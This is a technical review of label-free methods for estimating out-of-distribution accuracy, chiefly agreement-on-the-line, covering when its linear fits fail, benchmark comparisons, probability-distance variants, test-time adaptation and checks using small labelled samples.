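A few unusual models can also raise R². In Yu and colleagues' benchmark of label-free estimators, R² measures how well a method's scores fit the models' true accuracies. In one case, a handful of models with accuracies below 40% pushed R² to 0.912, although the rank correlation was only 0.475. The same could happen on an agreement plot. Teams that follow Saxena and colleagues stop some runs early to get a wider range of accuracies, and a few very weak runs could raise R² enough to pass the check. Refitting without the weakest models would show whether the line depends on them.

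Agreement points can also scatter when a set mixes models that follow different accuracy lines. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) compared 36 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels with 39 models trained on images and text. On severe shifts such as ObjectNet, the models trained with text often had higher OOD accuracy at the same or lower ID accuracy, so no single line described both groups. They found that a different ID measure predicted OOD accuracy for both groups. It measures how far a model's wrong answers are from the right ones in a class hierarchy, so mistaking an ostrich for a crane counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for a lion. The measure needs no OOD data, but it needs a hierarchy, so it is of little use for a task with three labels.

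### A straight line with the wrong slope

The check lets the team spot a failure when the agreement points scatter, but not when they fall on a straight line with the wrong slope, such as the near-diagonal line for CLIP probes that differed only in data order.

Unlabelled data can rule out some estimates in this case, but not many. When two classifiers give different answers to an input, at most one of them can be right. If A is their agreement on OOD data, their average accuracy is therefore at most

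A + ½(1 − A) = ½(1 + A)

Two models that agree on 60% of the OOD data have an average accuracy of at most 80%. For two near-identical copies that agree on 92%, the limit is 96%, so the bound does not rule out an estimate of 85% when the true accuracy is 70%.

Comparing the agreement lines of two groups of models can help detect a bad estimate without labels. All the CLIP probes lay on one accuracy line, whichever source of diversity Saxena and colleagues varied. One accuracy line can't match two different agreement lines, so if models with random heads and models trained on shuffled data give different agreement lines, at least one of those lines must be wrong. If one line is much closer to the diagonal, the likely cause is models that are too alike. The comparison can miss a problem that affects both groups. Fine-tuned BERT models had similarly high errors on Amazon reviews whether they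 differed in their random heads or their data ordering, so their two agreement lines may have been close to each other and both wrong.

A large fall in confidence is another sign that the estimate may be wrong. If a model's average confidence drops by ten points on the new data while agreement hardly changes, the copies may be making the same mistakes. Confidence can also fall because the model is badly calibrated, so the drop is a reason to investigate but can't be used to correct the estimate.

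Agreement can also fail to track accuracy for reasons unrelated to the choice of copies. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers divided images by how much blue they contained. This changed the balance between rare and common features. According to their theory, such a change makes agreement and accuracy inconsistent.

### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

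ALine normally predicts higher OOD accuracy for models with higher ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) made OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose by combining wrong labels with misleading cues, two common problems in training data.

Sanyal and colleagues first experimented on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the task is to say whether a digit is below five. They flipped some of the labels at random and coloured each digit so that its colour partly predicted its label. They trained small networks until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour predicted the label less well. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

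The second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers, all pretrained on ImageNet, on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. They varied the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
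|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example through early stopping | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

With clean labels, the relation stayed positive despite the misleading cue. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that label noise without the cue was not enough to change this in these datasets.

Their theory shows how the reversal can happen in a linear classifier. The inputs have some signal features, which determine the label, and many nuisance features, which don't. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier gives weight to k of them, and the following conditions hold:

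- Each of these weights has a size between τ and M.
- The shift pushes the classifier's score the wrong way, with an average strength of γ per unit of nuisance weight.
- C, the highest score of any input classified as positive, is at most kτγ.

If the shift in each feature varies independently with a spread of σ, it flips a correctly classified positive input with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

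Γ = (kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)

The shift pushes the score by at least kτγ on average, and this push has to overcome at most C. If τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, then with k = 50 nuisance features, Γ is 0.25 and the lower bound on the error rate is 22%. With k = 100, Γ is 4.5 and the bound is 99%.

Memorising wrong labels makes a classifier rely on more nuisance features, because the signal features can't explain those labels. In linear experiments, a larger noisy dataset raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

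Light fine-tuning should reduce this risk, because a model trained briefly at a low learning rate is unlikely to memorise wrong labels. This probably applies to the question-answering runs of Saxena and colleagues. Heavy fine-tuning on labels scraped from the web carries more risk, although a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme.

### What agreement would show under a reversal

The effect on ALine depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. This is an inference, because the experiments described above measured accuracy and don't establish it.

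If each model memorises the noise in its own way, the models' OOD mistakes will be mostly unrelated. Agreement will then fall on OOD data as it rises on ID data, and the agreement line will slope downwards like the accuracy line. R² doesn't depend on the sign of the slope, so such a line can pass the check, but the downward slope shows that something is wrong.

If the models all rely on the same misleading cue, such as a digit's colour, they will give the same wrong answer whenever it misleads them. Their OOD agreement can then stay high while their accuracy falls, and ALine would overestimate OOD accuracy. This seems more likely in these experiments because the models shared the wrong labels as well as the cue.

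A further problem on two-class tasks is that agreement rises as models get worse once their accuracy is below 50%. Two classifiers that make unrelated mistakes agree on 58% of inputs whether both are 70% accurate or both are 30% accurate.

### Independent tests

Yu and colleagues' benchmark, ODP-Bench, covers many of these difficult shifts and scores each method by how well it ranks models. Yu and colleagues name ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT as the best methods overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its answer when the input is slightly altered. COTT compares the predicted labels on the new data with the true labels on ID data and applies a threshold to the differences. The averages below are calculated from their results.

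| Method | Average rank correlation | Datasets above 0.7 | Camelyon17 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 19 of 29 | 0.296 | 0.052 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 20 of 29 | −0.637 | −0.530 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 18 of 29 | 0.668 | −0.853 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.51 | 15 of 27 | −0.513 | −0.786 |

Agreement is about as good as ATC on average, but it fails worse on the two medical datasets because it tends to rank the better models lower. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the test group contains only women who are ill. A model that calls most of them healthy has an accuracy below 50%, and in that range agreement rises as accuracy falls. This may explain the negative correlation between agreement and accuracy, but Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence on certain groups as a general reason for such failures.

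All three datasets that test a single group on which models do poorly were hard for most methods. When Yu and colleagues instead split the PACS images by object category, agreement had correlations of 0.68 to 0.92. They conclude that misleading cues, rather than small groups as such, play a key role in the failures.

ODP-Bench includes only two text datasets. One contains Amazon reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating. The other, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. Agreement had the highest correlation of any method on both datasets, with 0.810 on Amazon reviews and 0.818 on CivilComments. However, as in the comparison with ProjNorm, a high correlation doesn't show that the agreement line has the right slope.

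On PACS, agreement worked best for models pretrained on labelled images, while the other three methods improved with models pretrained without class labels, including CLIP. This is a mild warning for teams that use agreement with foundation models, but it comes from one dataset.

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

Agreement ignores how confident the models are. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, replaced it with measures of the distance between the models' full probability distributions. One is the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q over the possible labels is

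H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² )

The Hellinger distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 in a two-label task. A second model that gives it 0.8 is at a distance of 0.10 from the first, and a third that gives it 0.6 is at 0.26. All three models choose the same label, so ordinary agreement does not distinguish them.

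Schirmer and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers, which make 171 pairs, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran ALine-D with ordinary disagreement, the Hellinger distance and two other distances. The Hellinger distance had the lowest MAPE on 17 of the 22 corruptions where every measure had an R² above 0.95. For mild fog on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 2.26% to 0.70%.

The Hellinger distance lost its advantage on harder shifts. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the median error was 8.05% for ordinary disagreement and 10.15% for the Hellinger distance. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because Schirmer and colleagues define a model's error separately for each measure, as its distance from the correct label. The Hellinger version therefore appears to estimate a Hellinger error, not accuracy, and a team that wants accuracy would still need to convert it.

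They also found that both the accuracy and the agreement relations weakened as calibration got worse, whichever measure they used. Distances between distributions therefore improve only estimates that already work. They may be more useful for detecting shifts. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, the Hellinger distance separated shifted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 83.5%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary disagreement. A team that can easily detect a shift but finds its agreement line on the diagonal has one more reason to suspect that its models are too alike, although some detectable shifts don't reduce accuracy.

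### Adapting the models to the new data

In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the linear relationship instead of replacing the measure. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled data it has to classify. One simple method recomputes the averages that some networks use to rescale their internal values. Another, TENT, also updates a few parameters to make the model's predictions more certain.

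Kim, Sun and colleagues tested seven test-time adaptation methods on dozens of image architectures and nine kinds of shift. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² of the linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution agreement from 0.15 to 0.97, and the R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, it cut ALine's estimation error from 11.99% to 2.34%.

Their explanation uses the Gaussian theory of the accuracy line, which assumes that a shift changes only the scale of the data, not its shape. They measured the average features of each class, and how those features vary, on ID and OOD data. A cosine similarity of 1 between the ID and OOD measurements means that only the scale has changed.

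| Models on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Similarity of class means | Similarity of covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 0.691 | 0.750 |
| With recomputed averages | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| With TENT | 0.990 | 0.974 |

Adaptation with TENT turned a complicated shift into one that almost satisfies the theory. After adaptation, the change in scale implied an accuracy line with a slope of 0.753, and the measured slope was 0.778.

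After adaptation, the estimate applies to the adapted model, so a team can't use it to judge the original. The team also has to measure ID accuracy and agreement while the models are adapting. Adaptation lowered accuracy on some shifts, but the lines still held, so a team can compare settings without OOD labels. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, Kim, Sun and colleagues used this method to choose models within 1% of the best one's accuracy.

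Kim, Sun and colleagues tested only image models, so their results do not show whether test-time adaptation would also restore the line for language models. Most of the methods they tested rely on batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages across many inputs, but models such as GPT2 and BERT use layer normalisation, which treats each input separately. On vision transformers they used only one method, SAR, because the others can make those models collapse. SAR would be the natural one to try on language models. It might bring scattered models back onto a line, but lightly fine-tuned copies that are too alike could remain so after adapting to the same text.

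### Checks before using an estimate

The following checks are inferences from these results, and not a procedure that Saxena and colleagues tested.

A team can start with the agreement plot, checking the slope as well as R², refitting the line without the weakest models, and plotting each family of base models separately. It can then compare a group of models with random heads to a group that shares one head. If the points are scattered, a confidence method is a sensible fallback for image classification, though the evidence for text is weaker.

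Some methods, unlike agreement, need only one model. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model's predictions cover the possible labels, because a model that gives every input the same label can be very confident and still be wrong. Deng and colleagues found the nuclear norm, which is computed from the table of all predicted probabilities, the most reliable score in their tests. With two labels, it is 1 if the model is certain and splits its answers evenly, 0.71 if it is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.5 if it gives both labels equal probability on every input. In ODP-Bench, however, its rank correlation was above 0.7 on only 7 of 29 datasets and was −0.779 on CivilComments. Overruling an agreement estimate on this score alone would be unwise.

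The strongest check is a small labelled sample of the new data. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its accuracy on 100 random inputs will usually fall within nine points of that, and on 300 inputs within about five. Either sample is usually enough to show that an estimate of 85% is too high. The same labels work for every model, so checking more models requires no extra labelling.

The labelled sample has to be random, because copies that are too alike fail by agreeing on wrong answers, and labelling only the inputs on which they disagree would miss those errors. In the earlier two-class example, agreement stayed at 92% while accuracy fell from 85% to 70%. Both models were wrong on 28% of the inputs on which they agreed, compared with 12% if the estimate of 85% had been right. Labelling 100 of those inputs would reveal the difference.

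For mixed base models with a true F1 of 60, ALine's error on Amazon reviews is about two points. A random sample of roughly 300 labelled questions would match that error. For copies of GPT2-Medium with random heads, about 100 questions would match ALine's error. ALine saves a team that much labelling when its assumptions hold, and labelling a similar number of questions is enough to catch its largest errors.
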